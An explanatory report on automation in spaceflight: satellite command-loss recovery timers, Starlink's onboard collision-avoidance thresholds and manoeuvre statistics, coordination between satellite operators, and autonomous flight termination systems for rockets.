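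ECSS now has a more general rule that if no command arrives within a period the ground can set, the spacecraft must start its own recovery, which may mean reconfiguring its radio equipment or the whole system. This backs up the requirement that a spacecraft be commandable at any time in every mode, with at least two active receivers on different antennas. Certain essential commands must also work without any onboard software. On Galaxy 15, a timer that reset the command unit might have ended the episode within weeks, since a reset did restore control in December.

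A timer that is too short could make a healthy satellite interrupt its own service during a long ground station failure, while one that is too long gives an uncontrolled satellite more time to drift and transmit. Operators can restart the timer by sending a harmless command at intervals. If the ground system sends this command automatically, a restart shows that the radio link works but doesn't show whether anyone is watching.

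The timer was tested in 2022, when Intelsat lost contact with Galaxy 15 on 10 August, regained control on 14 August and lost it again the next day. A spokesperson told SpaceNews that the satellite was "otherwise operating nominally", with its payload working and pointed at the Earth. According to Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022), the payload switched itself off on 31 August.

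The protection against interference had worked, but the ground had still lost control. Intelsat thought space weather had probably locked up the satellite's baseband electronics, which handle its communication with the ground. The company moved its customers to another satellite. Via Satellite (2022) reported that Intelsat also arranged fly-bys with other satellite owners to avoid a collision, a risk it considered minimal.

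## Automatic collision avoidance in large constellations

SpaceX's Starlink satellites now make more than 1,100 manoeuvres a day to avoid other objects, without a person approving each one. No other owner has let software change orbits on this scale. By contrast, when Galaxy 15 drifted along the equator in 2010, the owners of neighbouring satellites could prepare for each of its 15 fly-bys.

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Objects in low orbit travel at about 8 kilometres per second, so two approaching head-on cover the last kilometre in less than a tenth of a second. Avoidance therefore depends on predictions made hours or days earlier. Semafor's *Chinese and Starlink satellites nearly collide in space* (2025) cites research suggesting that two satellites pass within a kilometre of each other every 22 seconds. Almost all of these passes are harmless,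 and it is difficult to identify the few that might not be.

### From tracking data to a new path

Radars and telescopes measure the positions of objects in orbit, and the US military keeps a catalogue of them. It held 35,463 objects in October 2026, according to the UK Space Agency's *How we protected the UK and space in October 2026* (2026). Satellite owners usually know more about their own satellites than the catalogue shows, including which burns they have planned. They put this information into an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions over time, ideally with an estimate of how wrong each position might be.

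NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement*, which the agency and SpaceX signed in 2021, describes the usual process. Owners upload their ephemerides to the data-sharing website Space-Track.org. A military squadron checks them against the catalogue for close approaches over about the next week and sends the owner a conjunction data message for each one. The owner then assesses the risk, decides whether to manoeuvre and carries out any manoeuvre.

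SpaceX has moved these last steps onto the satellite. It uploads the messages to the constellation, and each satellite calculates its own risk and, if necessary, plans and performs a burn. The burn makes the old ephemeris wrong, so SpaceX has to publish a new one that other owners can check against their satellites' orbits. It updates its ephemerides every hour.

| Step | Where it happens for Starlink | What people still decide |
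|---|---|---|
| Track objects and predict their paths | Mostly on the ground, partly with cameras on the satellites | Which sources of data to use |
| Search for close approaches | On the ground | How often to search, and how wide a margin to use |
| Calculate the collision probability | On the satellite | The method and the assumed size of each object |
| Compare it with a threshold | On the satellite | The threshold and any minimum distance |
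| Plan and perform the manoeuvre | On the satellite | Which other satellites will hold their course |
| Publish the new ephemeris | On the ground | How often to publish, and to whom |

People have moved from judging individual conjunctions to setting rules and making agreements. Starlink still keeps collision-avoidance operators available at all hours for other satellite owners who want to discuss a conjunction.

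The decision that SpaceX describes to regulators follows a fixed rule, in which the satellite compares a calculated number with a limit. This does not require machine learning, but press accounts often describe the system as artificial intelligence. In *Our increasingly cluttered skies*, for example, Hyman writes of "autonomous AI guidance systems".

### How the probability works

The collision probability is the estimated chance that two objects will collide in a given conjunction. It reflects how uncertain their positions are.

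The standard calculation for a fast encounter uses the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion at closest approach. Its inputs are the predicted separation in that plane (m), the combined uncertainty of the two positions (C, a matrix called the covariance) and the sum of the two objects' radii (R). If the errors follow a bell curve, the collision probability is

Pc = 1 / (2π √det C) × ∬ exp[−½ (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)] dx, taken over all x with |x| ≤ R

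The true separation is uncertain and is described by a probability distribution centred on the predicted separation. The objects collide if the true separation is smaller than their combined radius, so the collision probability is the share of the distribution that falls inside a circle of that radius around zero separation.

The formula becomes simpler if the uncertainty is the same in both directions of the plane (σ) and much larger than the objects. With d as the predicted miss distance,

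Pc ≈ R² / (2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Suppose two satellites have a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 300 metres. The cases in the table differ only in how well ground operators know the satellites' positions.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Collision probability | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 in 2 million | No | Yes |
| 1 km | 1 in 21,000 | No | Yes |
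| 200 m | 1 in 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 m | 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
| 50 m | 1 in 3 billion | No | No |

When two objects are going to pass close to each other without colliding, the estimated probability of collision first rises as tracking improves, because the range of possible positions narrows around the near miss. It then falls steeply once that range no longer includes a collision. According to KeepTrack, this is why operators do not act on the first warning. They watch a series of updates and manoeuvre only if the probability stays high as the uncertainty shrinks.

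A low collision probability can mean either that the satellites will almost certainly miss or that their predicted positions are very uncertain. At an uncertainty of 10 kilometres, an owner who moves a satellite only when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 would do nothing, although the data give little reason for confidence that the satellites will miss. A much lower limit would trigger a manoeuvre in this case, but it would also make satellites dodge many objects that better data would have shown to be harmless.

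### A limit of 3 in 10 million

SpaceX reports on Starlink twice a year to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the constellation's radio links. In the report filed in July 2026, SpaceX (2026) says that its satellites manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. It gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. A separate rule about miss distance triggers some manoeuvres.

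Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, of which the older generation made 65,137 and the newer one 142,015. These figures equate to about 36 manoeuvres a year for each older satellite and 46 for each newer one. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives a total of 148,696 for the previous half-year, so the number rose by 39 per cent in six months.

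The constellation's growth explains much of the increase. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in one layer of orbit roughly quadruples the number of pairs to monitor. This probably overstates the effect within Starlink, since one owner can keep its own satellites apart. Between 2024 and June 2026, Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites to 10,000, and the number of other working satellites grew from about 4,000 to 6,000. The number of pairs with one satellite from each group therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5. Yearly manoeuvres more than tripled, but SpaceX has also tightened its threshold over the years.

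The ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often were all satellites belonging to other owners, and together they caused 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5 per cent of the total. A Chinese satellite called Tiantie Keji caused the most, about ten a day. An agreement with the owner of such a satellite might prevent more manoeuvres than a better algorithm would.

Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026) reports that at ESA, a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 usually prompts several teams to work on a plan but does not change the orbit by itself. The article relays an argument from The Space Review, an online magazine, that under full automation the probability alone is enough to authorise a manoeuvre. The same probability can call for different decisions depending on how old the data are, whether the other object can move, whether a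 crewed spacecraft is nearby and how much fuel is left. A burn can also interrupt a satellite's service and create new close approaches with other satellites.

These are good reasons to use more than one number, but they do not require a person to judge each case. Engineers can write the age of the data or the presence of a crew into the rule, and SpaceX has already added a distance limit. Mediasat also describes a compromise that applies the function-by-function approach to autonomy to a single manoeuvre, by keeping assessing the situation, choosing a response and authorising it separate. People could approve small, reversible corrections in advance and keep stricter conditions for large orbit changes or moves near protected zones.

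### What human review would take

The reporting period had 182 days, so Starlink satellites averaged about 1,138 avoidance manoeuvres a day. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would take 569 hours a day, which would require nearly 24 people on duty at all times. At 5.4 full-time staff per seat, SpaceX would need about 130 reviewers. An operator with six hours a day for the work would have a fan-out of only about 100 satellites, and the reviews would fill all six hours.

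The 30 minutes per review is an assumption. Spending two minutes on each proposal would take only 38 hours a day in total, but that is too short for a proper review. SpaceX could probably afford 130 reviewers, so cost alone does not rule out human approval. A more serious problem is that reviewers could start approving proposals out of habit, because nearly all of them would be reasonable.

The threshold and the automation also depend on each other. An owner who needed a person to approve every manoeuvre would have a strong incentive to set a higher threshold. SpaceX does not report how many of its conjunctions exceeded 1 in 10,000, but the number must be much smaller than the number of manoeuvres, and people might well be able to review those. Requiring approval for every manoeuvre at the present threshold would waste most of the reviewers' effort on cases that other owners ignore.

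### Twenty-two unreduced risks

The FCC requires SpaceX to report every case in which a satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended. There were 22 in the six months to May 2026, or roughly one for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

| Cause | Older satellites | Newer satellites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar predictions of the other object | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Newly launched objects not yet properly tracked | 3 | 2 | 5 |
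| Space-Track.org outage delayed a message | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Another satellite manoeuvred, with a poor ephemeris or none | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Five of the radar cases involved RBSP A, a retired NASA science satellite whose long booms and elongated orbit make it hard to track.

Neither launch screening nor the military's routine screening covered the newly launched objects. Launch safety checks end soon after the rocket releases its satellites, and the military can take from one day to several weeks to catalogue the satellites and begin screening them. SpaceX releases its own satellites at about 300 kilometres, where there is little traffic, and tries to upload their ephemerides within hours. Other owners may release theirs directly into a busy altitude.

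One Chinese launch in December 2025 caused three of the five cases. Thubron's *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become* reports that a satellite from that launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, apparently without coordination. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that it had chosen its launch window to avoid known objects and that the pass happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket. Each party could therefore regard the risk as someone else's responsibility.

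SpaceX attributes all 22 cases to missing, late or inconsistent data, and none to an error in the onboard software. If so, a human reviewer would have made little difference, because they would have seen the same data. But SpaceX classified the events itself, and it doesn't publish the probability or miss distance for each one. The list also leaves out risks that nobody detected.

When a satellite loses the ability to manoeuvre, all the others have to move around it. SpaceX therefore retires satellites early if it expects their hardware to become unreliable. The filing lists four satellites that lost the ability to manoeuvre, one in March and three in June 2026, after the reporting period.

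### Unannounced manoeuvres

Automatic avoidance works best against debris, which follows a natural path. Another working satellite can change course after others have predicted its path. Only about half of the roughly 650 manoeuvring satellites that Starlinks encountered in 2026 had owners who shared ephemerides, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*, which summarises a SpaceX note of 6 October 2026. SpaceX also counted about 164,000 approaches in six months that came less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre. Most were probably harmless, but if the manoeuvre had created a danger, the Starlink would have lacked the information to avoid it.

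Some satellite owners don't share their ephemerides because they want to protect commercial information, and others cannot get permission from their governments. UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches* reports that the problem largely concerns Chinese and Russian satellites, although some American, European and Japanese owners also keep their data private. No global treaty requires them to share it. Shared ephemerides can also be unreliable. SpaceX has received some that wrongly showed satellites in stable circular orbits re-entering the atmosphere, and others that allowed far too little for error.

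SpaceX tracks other objects in orbit with its satellites' star trackers, the cameras they use to find their orientation from the stars. SpaceX's *Stargaze* reports that nearly 30,000 of these cameras record passing objects about 30 million times a day. Software on the ground combines the sightings into predicted paths and distributes new conjunction messages within minutes, compared with several hours for older systems. The company estimates that the system detects about 90 per cent of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink orbits.

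On 1 October 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 kilometres from another satellite. Less than five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change in less than an hour, the Starlink satellite moved, and the two passed a kilometre apart.

SpaceX argues that it might not have avoided the danger if the response had required human approval. The times in its account only partly support this. More than three hours remained after Stargaze detected the change, and a person on duty could have approved a manoeuvre in a few minutes. Faster detection mattered more, because the military's screening runs only every eight hours and might not have produced a warning.

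Another pass, in August 2026, left less time for a person or a computer to respond. The updated warning reached the Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before closest approach, too late for it to use its thrusters. The satellite turned its body and solar panels edge-on to make itself the smallest possible target, and the other satellite passed 134 metres away. Turning edge-on reduces R in the formula but doesn't change the miss distance. A satellite can do this at the last moment, but only if the response is automatic.

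SpaceX's October note describes close passes, not collisions, but debris continues to appear from elsewhere. *A dead Soviet satellite just broke apart in orbit (again)* (Tingley, 2026) reported on 8 October that an old Soviet satellite had fragmented for the second time since 2004. The UK Space Agency recorded no new break-ups in October, so the event probably happened earlier, or the agency and Tingley count break-ups differently. The satellite did not belong to a modern constellation, but satellites that cross its orbit may have to avoid the fragments.

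### Do tiny risks add up?

Hugh Lewis, who studies space sustainability at the University of Birmingham, expects a Starlink satellite to collide with something eventually, despite all the manoeuvres. He told Pultarova that a manoeuvre reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million, which is negligible for a single event but adds up to a considerable risk for the whole constellation over a million events. He expects Starlink to reach a total of a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027, and possibly to make more than a million a year by 2030.

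If there are N manoeuvres, each with a small and independent leftover probability p, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−Np)

The table applies this to the 355,848 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026 and to Lewis's million.

| Leftover probability (p) | 355,848 manoeuvres | 1,000,000 manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 30% | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million | 10% | 26% |
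| 1 in 10 million | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Lewis is right that small risks add up, and SpaceX does not seem to disagree. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti* reports that Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice-president for Starlink, made a similar point about large numbers at a conference in October 2026. However, the result depends heavily on p, and one in a million seems too high for the remaining risk after a typical manoeuvre. It is above SpaceX's own trigger of 3 in 10 million, so a satellite with that much risk left would have to manoeuvre again if it had time.

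The collision probability that usually remains after a manoeuvre could be far smaller. With the combined radius of 10 metres used earlier, a satellite that moves to a miss distance of 1 kilometre has a remaining probability of about 5 in a billion if the uncertainty is 200 metres. At 250 metres, the probability is nearly 60 times higher, almost enough to trigger another manoeuvre. An owner who slightly underestimates the uncertainty may therefore greatly underestimate the risk. This sensitivity makes it hard to say which row of the table applies, and SpaceX does not publish an average.

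Counting only manoeuvres also leaves out the risk from conjunctions below the threshold, which adds up even though satellites take no action in them. An average is also a poor guide to the cases in which avoidance fails. If each of the 22 unreduced risks had carried a probability of 1 in 1,000, together they would have meant a 2.2 per cent chance of a collision in six months. At 1 in 100 million each, all 207,152 manoeuvres would have added only 0.2 per cent. Under these assumptions, most of the danger comes from a few conjunctions with bad data, and better tracking would reduce it more than another small cut in the threshold.

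### Dodging ghosts

Sgobba objects that many manoeuvres avoid collisions that would not have happened. He told Pultarova that the predicted collision probabilities are highly inaccurate, mainly because air drag changes with space weather in ways that nobody can yet predict. Satellites are therefore "frequently dodging ghosts", which uses up fuel and shortens their working lives.

Any cautious threshold leads to mostly needless manoeuvres, even with perfect calculations. At a threshold probability of 3 in 10 million, satellites would have to make more than three million manoeuvres to prevent one collision. At the industry standard, they would have to make 10,000. The disagreement is about how many needless manoeuvres are worth making to avoid a rare collision.

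The operator of a large fleet has reason to accept more avoidance manoeuvres. Suppose every satellite has one conjunction a year with a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, well below the industry's standard threshold for manoeuvring. An operator with one satellite can ignore it. An operator with 10,000 satellites that ignored all such conjunctions would face a 9.5 per cent chance of a collision each year. A threshold that suits a single scientific satellite may therefore be too high for Starlink. SpaceX describes its approach as costly and says it follows it "out of an abundance of caution". A collision could also create thousands of fragments that threaten other operators' satellites.

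Sgobba's argument is stronger where one satellite's manoeuvre affects others. Each unnecessary burn makes the satellite's predicted path out of date and may create a new conjunction, to which another satellite has to respond. This may be manageable with one careful owner who publishes new paths every hour, but it is harder when several automated constellations share a layer of orbit. Lewis would prefer to keep them at separate altitudes, but the first company to occupy an altitude would then exclude the rest. Sgobba wants applicants for new constellations to tell regulators how many manoeuvres they expect, and whether their satellites have enough fuel and automation to perform them.

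### When both sides can move

Two satellites can still collide after each owner correctly calculates an avoidance manoeuvre, if each assumes the other satellite will stay in its current orbit. Suppose the satellites are due to meet at the same height. They will miss if one rises by 500 metres, but if both do, they are back on a collision course.

The simplest remedy is for one side to promise not to move. Under the 2021 agreement, NASA holds its planned course when one of its spacecraft has a conjunction with a Starlink, and the Starlink moves. The exception is when SpaceX reports that a Starlink cannot move, for example because of a failed thruster or a bad launch. A NASA mission that needs an unscreened manoeuvre within 24 hours must contact SpaceX, and it should give at least eight hours' notice of emergency changes. SpaceX agrees to keep operational Starlinks out of a box around the International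 Space Station that extends 2 kilometres above and below it and 25 kilometres in the other directions.

NASA thus gives up some freedom to act in exchange for predictability. The arrangement requires unusual trust in another party's software, and both sides promise only "reasonable efforts". It works because the two sides agreed on it in advance and report changes in time. Reaching separate agreements with every owner would be much harder, especially with those who do not publish contact details.

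SpaceX also divides responsibility by time when another satellite passes through an orbital layer that Starlink uses. The other satellite's operator is responsible for avoiding a collision while the conjunction is still far off, and the Starlink satellite takes over nearer the time. If the operator does nothing, or does too little, the Starlink satellite can still move. Operators therefore don't need to call each other about each conjunction, but the visiting satellite must not manoeuvre after the Starlink satellite has taken over, because their manoeuvres could again conflict.

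SpaceX reports that it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026. Outside these agreements, other satellites manoeuvred for Starlinks fewer than 20 times. SpaceX's automatic system therefore does nearly all the avoidance work, which makes things simpler for other operators as long as that system works.

### Aeolus and OneWeb

Earlier cases show that coordination can fail when it depends on messages between people. On 2 September 2019, ESA fired the thrusters of Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite, to avoid a Starlink satellite. ESA and SpaceX had exchanged emails on 28 August, when the estimated collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX did not plan to move its satellite. The estimate later rose to more than 1 in 1,000, over ten times ESA's limit. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had prevented the on-call operator from seeing the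 later messages. ESA had to decide alone and moved Aeolus about half an orbit before the expected closest approach.

The failure occurred in the tool that was supposed to alert a person, not in either side's calculations. An onboard system would not have needed the pager, but it would still have needed an agreement about which satellite should move. If the Starlink satellite had also responded automatically, ESA would have had to know which direction it would move.

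The OneWeb encounter in spring 2021 remains disputed. US military alerts reportedly gave a predicted distance of about 58 metres and a collision probability of 1.3 per cent. OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system so that the OneWeb satellite could move safely. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no near miss, that the probability had never reached the threshold for a manoeuvre, and that the satellites would not have collided even if neither had moved.

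The two accounts may differ partly because they rely on different data or describe different moments, since a collision probability can be high in one update and negligible in a later one. If OneWeb's account of the automation is correct, switching off one satellite's automatic response was a reasonable way for SpaceX to make sure that only the other moved. The NASA agreement uses the same principle, but here SpaceX had to apply it by hand, for one conjunction, after the alerts had arrived. People cannot do this for each of a thousand manoeuvres a day.

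### Starling's tests with Starlink

NASA's Starling mission tried to automate the agreement itself. Its four small satellites could plan their own manoeuvres. NASA meant to fly them at 555 kilometres, but SpaceNews reported that the agency's collision analysts advised going 10 kilometres higher because Starlink satellites already used the lower altitude. The two groups were still close enough for a test of how automated constellations could share space.

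After its main mission, Starling began an extension called Starling 1.5. NASA and SpaceX designed a ground-based screening service where both could submit trajectories. The service quickly reported any conjunctions, and an owner could then accept responsibility for moving its satellite. The satellite calculated the collision probability on board, planned a manoeuvre if the risk was high, and had the new path checked through the ground service before carrying it out. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility and planned its own response.

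A claim of responsibility settles which satellite will move, something the Aeolus operators tried to settle by email. The other satellite can then hold its course, and it also receives the moving satellite's planned path. NASA describes the test as demonstrating a potential solution. It involved only two partners, who had worked out the procedure together. A general system would also need rules for cases where both satellites claim responsibility, neither does, or one accepts and then fails to move.

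It would also depend on the shared service. Outages of Space-Track.org had already caused three of Starlink's 22 unreduced risks, so satellites would need a fallback rule for when it was unavailable. The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space. By August 2026 it had 70 major users and covered more than 11,345 satellites, according to Mediasat, but it does not require participating owners to follow common rules for manoeuvres.

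### The storm of May 2024

All these arrangements assume that satellites can predict their own paths for at least a few hours. In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades heated and expanded the upper atmosphere, which slowed satellites in low orbit. They began to lose height, and thousands of them fired their thrusters to climb back. A storm in February 2022 had brought down newly launched SpaceX satellites.

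William Parker and Richard Linares of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the event in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm* (2024). Most of the manoeuvring satellites were Starlinks, whose orbit control is automatic. Even forecasts made a day ahead misjudged the storm's strength and duration. Parker and Linares concluded that unpredictable drag, combined with many satellites manoeuvring at once, made it very difficult or impossible to identify possible conjunctions during the storm and for some days afterwards.

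The satellites made these burns to maintain altitude, not to avoid collisions, and each burn was sensible for the satellite that made it. Together, they made thousands of predictions out of date at once. A lower probability threshold offers only limited protection here. In the earlier example, if the uncertainty grows from 200 metres to 10 kilometres, the calculated probability falls from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 2 million, although the satellites are no safer. Software that uses only the probability could therefore respond less when its data are least certain.

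Operators could hardly have taken manual control of thousands of satellites during the storm. They can prepare for the next one by deciding how far a satellite may drop before it has to correct its orbit, whether to spread the burns over several hours, and how quickly to publish new ephemerides. They can also set the software to treat a sudden loss of accuracy as a warning in itself.

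## Automatic destruction of off-course rockets

A rocket that turns off course soon after liftoff may leave only seconds to decide whether to destroy it, whereas Starlink satellites usually have hours to avoid a collision. Destruction is also irreversible, unlike safe mode, from which a satellite can usually return. For more than half a century an officer on the ground made the decision, but an onboard computer now makes it on a growing number of rockets.

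### The impact point and the officer

The flight safety officer mainly watches the impact point, where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped. If one ignores the air and the Earth's curvature, the calculation is short. For a rocket at height h, climbing at speed v_z and moving horizontally at speed v_x, the time to fall and the distance to the impact point are

T = (v_z + √(v_z² + 2gh)) / g

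distance = v_x × T

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². A rocket 30 kilometres up that climbs at 800 metres per second and moves out to sea at 700 would fall for about 195 seconds and land some 136 kilometres ahead. Suppose a jammed nozzle now makes the engines push it sideways at 10 m/s². After one second the rocket is only 5 metres off its path, but its impact point has moved sideways by about 2 kilometres.

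The impact point therefore reveals a fault long before the rocket's position does, but only if the computer knows the rocket's speed accurately. Radar measures position, and according to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), the range's computer typically needed several seconds of smoothed data to calculate speed from it. Telemetry from the rocket's own guidance system was faster and could reveal a failure during stage separation three or four seconds before radar did. But the guidance system may itself have failed. During a Minuteman III missile test in March 1990, guidance data indicated a safe condition while the impact point was moving rapidly away from the planned path. The US ranges required two independent sources of tracking data, and officers compared them.

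Analysts draw the destruct lines well short of the places they protect, because an explosion only 10 to 15 seconds after liftoff can scatter debris over many thousands of feet. The National Academies recommended tying the lines to an explicit standard of risk, such as an average of 30 casualties per million launches. At most ranges, a rule also let the officer use judgement to end an obviously erratic flight, even if the impact point had not crossed a line.

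From 1988 to November 1999, officers at the two main US ranges, in Florida and California, sent 22 destruct commands in 604 launches, 14 to missiles and 8 to space rockets. No launch worker or member of the public had died or been seriously injured in 4,600 launches over fifty years. The National Research Council found that rockets often broke up before anyone could react, so the officers deserve only part of the credit for this record. When a Titan IV lost its guidance about 40 seconds after liftoff in August 1998, the officer sent the command at 45 seconds, but aerodynamic forces destroyed the rocket.

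### How long the officer has

*A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a Mobility Engineering Technology article about a supplier of autonomous systems, puts the officer's time to read the data and decide at about 2.5 seconds. It gets this figure by subtracting the time needed to send the command from a window of three to five seconds. The article cites no source for the figure, and the subtraction is imprecise because it implies that sending the command takes anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

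Other sources estimate that the officer alone takes three to five seconds. Brian Hall of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center gave that figure for the officer's decision in Jonathan O'Callaghan's 2023 *Aerospace America* article on termination systems. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, a 2019 presentation, lists three to five seconds as the time saved by removing the officer, and *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* (2024) gives the same range for human reaction time. So 2.5 seconds is plausible for a quick decision, but three to five is the better-supported estimate.

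Delays vary a good deal, which a single number doesn't show. The 2008 text of the US Code of Federal Regulations required analysts to work out a distribution of delays that covered different kinds of failure, variation in human response time, and hardware and software delays. As with a satellite, the total delay must be shorter than the time until the fault does harm.

The table shows how far the impact point of the rocket above moves sideways during each delay, at 2 kilometres per second. The officer's four seconds are within the reported range, and the other times are illustrative.

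| Step | Officer on the ground | Computer on the rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the change | 3 s | 0.2 s |
| Decide | 4 s | 1 s |
| Send the command and set off the charges | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 7.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Movement of the impact point | 15 km | 2.6 km |

If an officer rather than a computer decided when to destroy a rocket, analysts would have to draw the destruct line more than 12 kilometres further from the coast. A rocket that strayed into that extra area would be destroyed even if it could have recovered. Hall says the computer decides at "the millisecond level". The table uses one second because engineers make the computer wait, so that one bad reading cannot destroy a rocket.

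### Sensors, processors and votes

*An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, by Bull and Lanzi, describes a prototype that they and other NASA engineers were building in 2008. The prototype uses satellite navigation and inertial sensors to track the rocket's position and speed. Satellite navigation is accurate, but exhaust, jamming or a blocked antenna can interrupt the signal. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without needing a signal, but their errors grow with time, so the system uses satellite navigation to correct them.

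Up to four processors, in two separate boxes, each read every sensor. A processor first rejects data that arrive late, are corrupted or make no physical sense. It then compares the remaining sensors and ignores any that disagree with the main group. Finally, it uses the data that are left to calculate the impact point and check the rules.

To end the flight, a processor sends an "arm" signal and then a "fire" signal. Two voting circuits count the signals from all the processors, and each circuit can set off the explosives through its own path. The system has its own batteries and does not depend on the rocket's flight computer, because a fault that sends the rocket off course might disable that computer too. NASA aimed to demonstrate 99.9 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

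None of this uses machine learning. Safety staff choose from four types of rule and write them in a file that people can read. A boundary rule checks whether the rocket or its impact point is inside a closed line on the map. A gate rule checks whether either has passed a line, which may itself move during the flight. A threshold rule compares a value such as the rate of turn with a limit, and a "green-time" rule covers the loss of navigation data. In simplified form, two of these rules and the timer that follows them might look like this:

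```
BOUNDARY
IF the engines are burning
AND the impact point is outside the corridor
THEN a destruct condition exists

GREEN TIME
IF navigation data have been missing for longer than
   the rocket would need to reach a limit
THEN a destruct condition exists

TIMER
While a destruct condition exists, count up.
Otherwise count down, but never below zero.
IF the count passes 0.5 seconds, ARM
IF the count passes 1 second, FIRE
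```

### One flight through the rules

Suppose the rocket carries three processors, two of which must agree. At 80 seconds after liftoff, its impact point is 6 kilometres from the northern edge of the corridor when the nozzle jams and the engines begin to push the rocket north. The impact point moves towards the edge at 2 kilometres per second and crosses it at 83 seconds. Each processor detects that the boundary rule is broken and starts its timer. The processors arm at 83.5 seconds and fire at 84 seconds, when the impact point is 2 kilometres outside the corridor and the rocket itself is only about 80 metres off its path.

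If one processor had frozen, the other two would still have formed a majority. If noise in the data had put the impact point outside the corridor for 0.3 seconds, the timers would have counted back to zero and the flight would have continued. A rocket that weaves along the edge, repeatedly spending 0.5 seconds outside and 0.2 seconds inside, would exceed the 1-second limit. The count rises to 0.5, falls to 0.3, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.6, and passes 1 on the third excursion. Bull and Lanzi chose a timer that counts down gradually because one that reset at every return to the corridor would let such a rocket fly on indefinitely.

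If the navigation data had failed at 80 seconds, the rocket would have needed three seconds to reach the edge, so under the green-time rule the timers would have started at 83 seconds.

Other designers use more rules. *Next Generation Flight Termination System for Launchers* (Gente and Hirth, 2023), a study for ESA, adds rules for rockets that fly straight up, tumble or can no longer reach orbit. The system can also permanently rule out termination later in the flight, once destroying the rocket would no longer protect anyone. Gente and Hirth tested the rules on simulated failures but could not yet give a figure for the system's reliability.

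### Why the ranges changed over

The old method needed tracking stations and powerful transmitters within sight of the rocket all along its route. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin estimated that range support cost about $500,000 for each Atlas or Delta launch, with another $200,000 for tests of the termination and tracking equipment, according to the National Research Council. Most of the radars dated from the early 1950s. Bull and Lanzi report that military radars on nearby frequencies had at times left ranges temporarily unable to send a destruct command.

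General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Florida range, estimated that a launch involved about 16 range systems under the old method and about five with an autonomous system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. The Space Force expected to free 13 staff once every launch company had changed over. That is a small number for a range of this size, so wages are very unlikely to have been the main reason for the change.

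Turnaround time probably mattered more. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel, told O'Callaghan that the ground equipment often took 72 hours to set up for a different rocket. He doubted that SpaceX could launch once or twice a week if it still relied on that equipment. Breakdowns seem to have been a lesser problem. From 1993 to 1998, faulty range instruments caused many short delays but forced the two ranges to call off only eight of 288 launch attempts or launches.

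An onboard system also keeps working beyond the horizon, where a ground station cannot see the rocket. This opened routes such as the one south from Cape Canaveral, which the ground equipment was badly placed to cover. It can also protect the public from several vehicles at once. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* gives the example of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, whose two side boosters fly back to land at the same time and could overwhelm a manual system.

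### From test flights to a requirement

NASA first flight-tested the system on 5 April 2006, on a small research rocket in New Mexico, without connecting it to explosives. One of its two processors had rules that a normal flight would satisfy. The other had three extra rules that a normal flight would break, including one protecting a fictitious island and one requiring a third stage on a two-stage rocket. The first processor issued no destruct command, and the second issued one for each of the three violations.

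In the second test, on 21 March 2007, the system flew on SpaceX's Falcon 1, which unexpectedly went out of control and did not reach orbit. Both processors armed and fired, again without explosives. Telemetry confirmed that the command was triggered by a moving gate, a rule NASA's team had written to stand in for an officer's judgement of erratic flight. But the team had not matched its rules to those of the range, so the test did not establish whether the software and the range's officer would have acted at the same moment.

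A Falcon 9 launched from NASA's Kennedy Space Center on 19 February 2017 was the first rocket to rely on an autonomous system at a US range. General Jay Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, confirmed this to reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The system had flown on several earlier launches in "shadow" mode, in which it made decisions but could not carry them out. Wayne Monteith, who approved its use, remembers the launch as "very tense".

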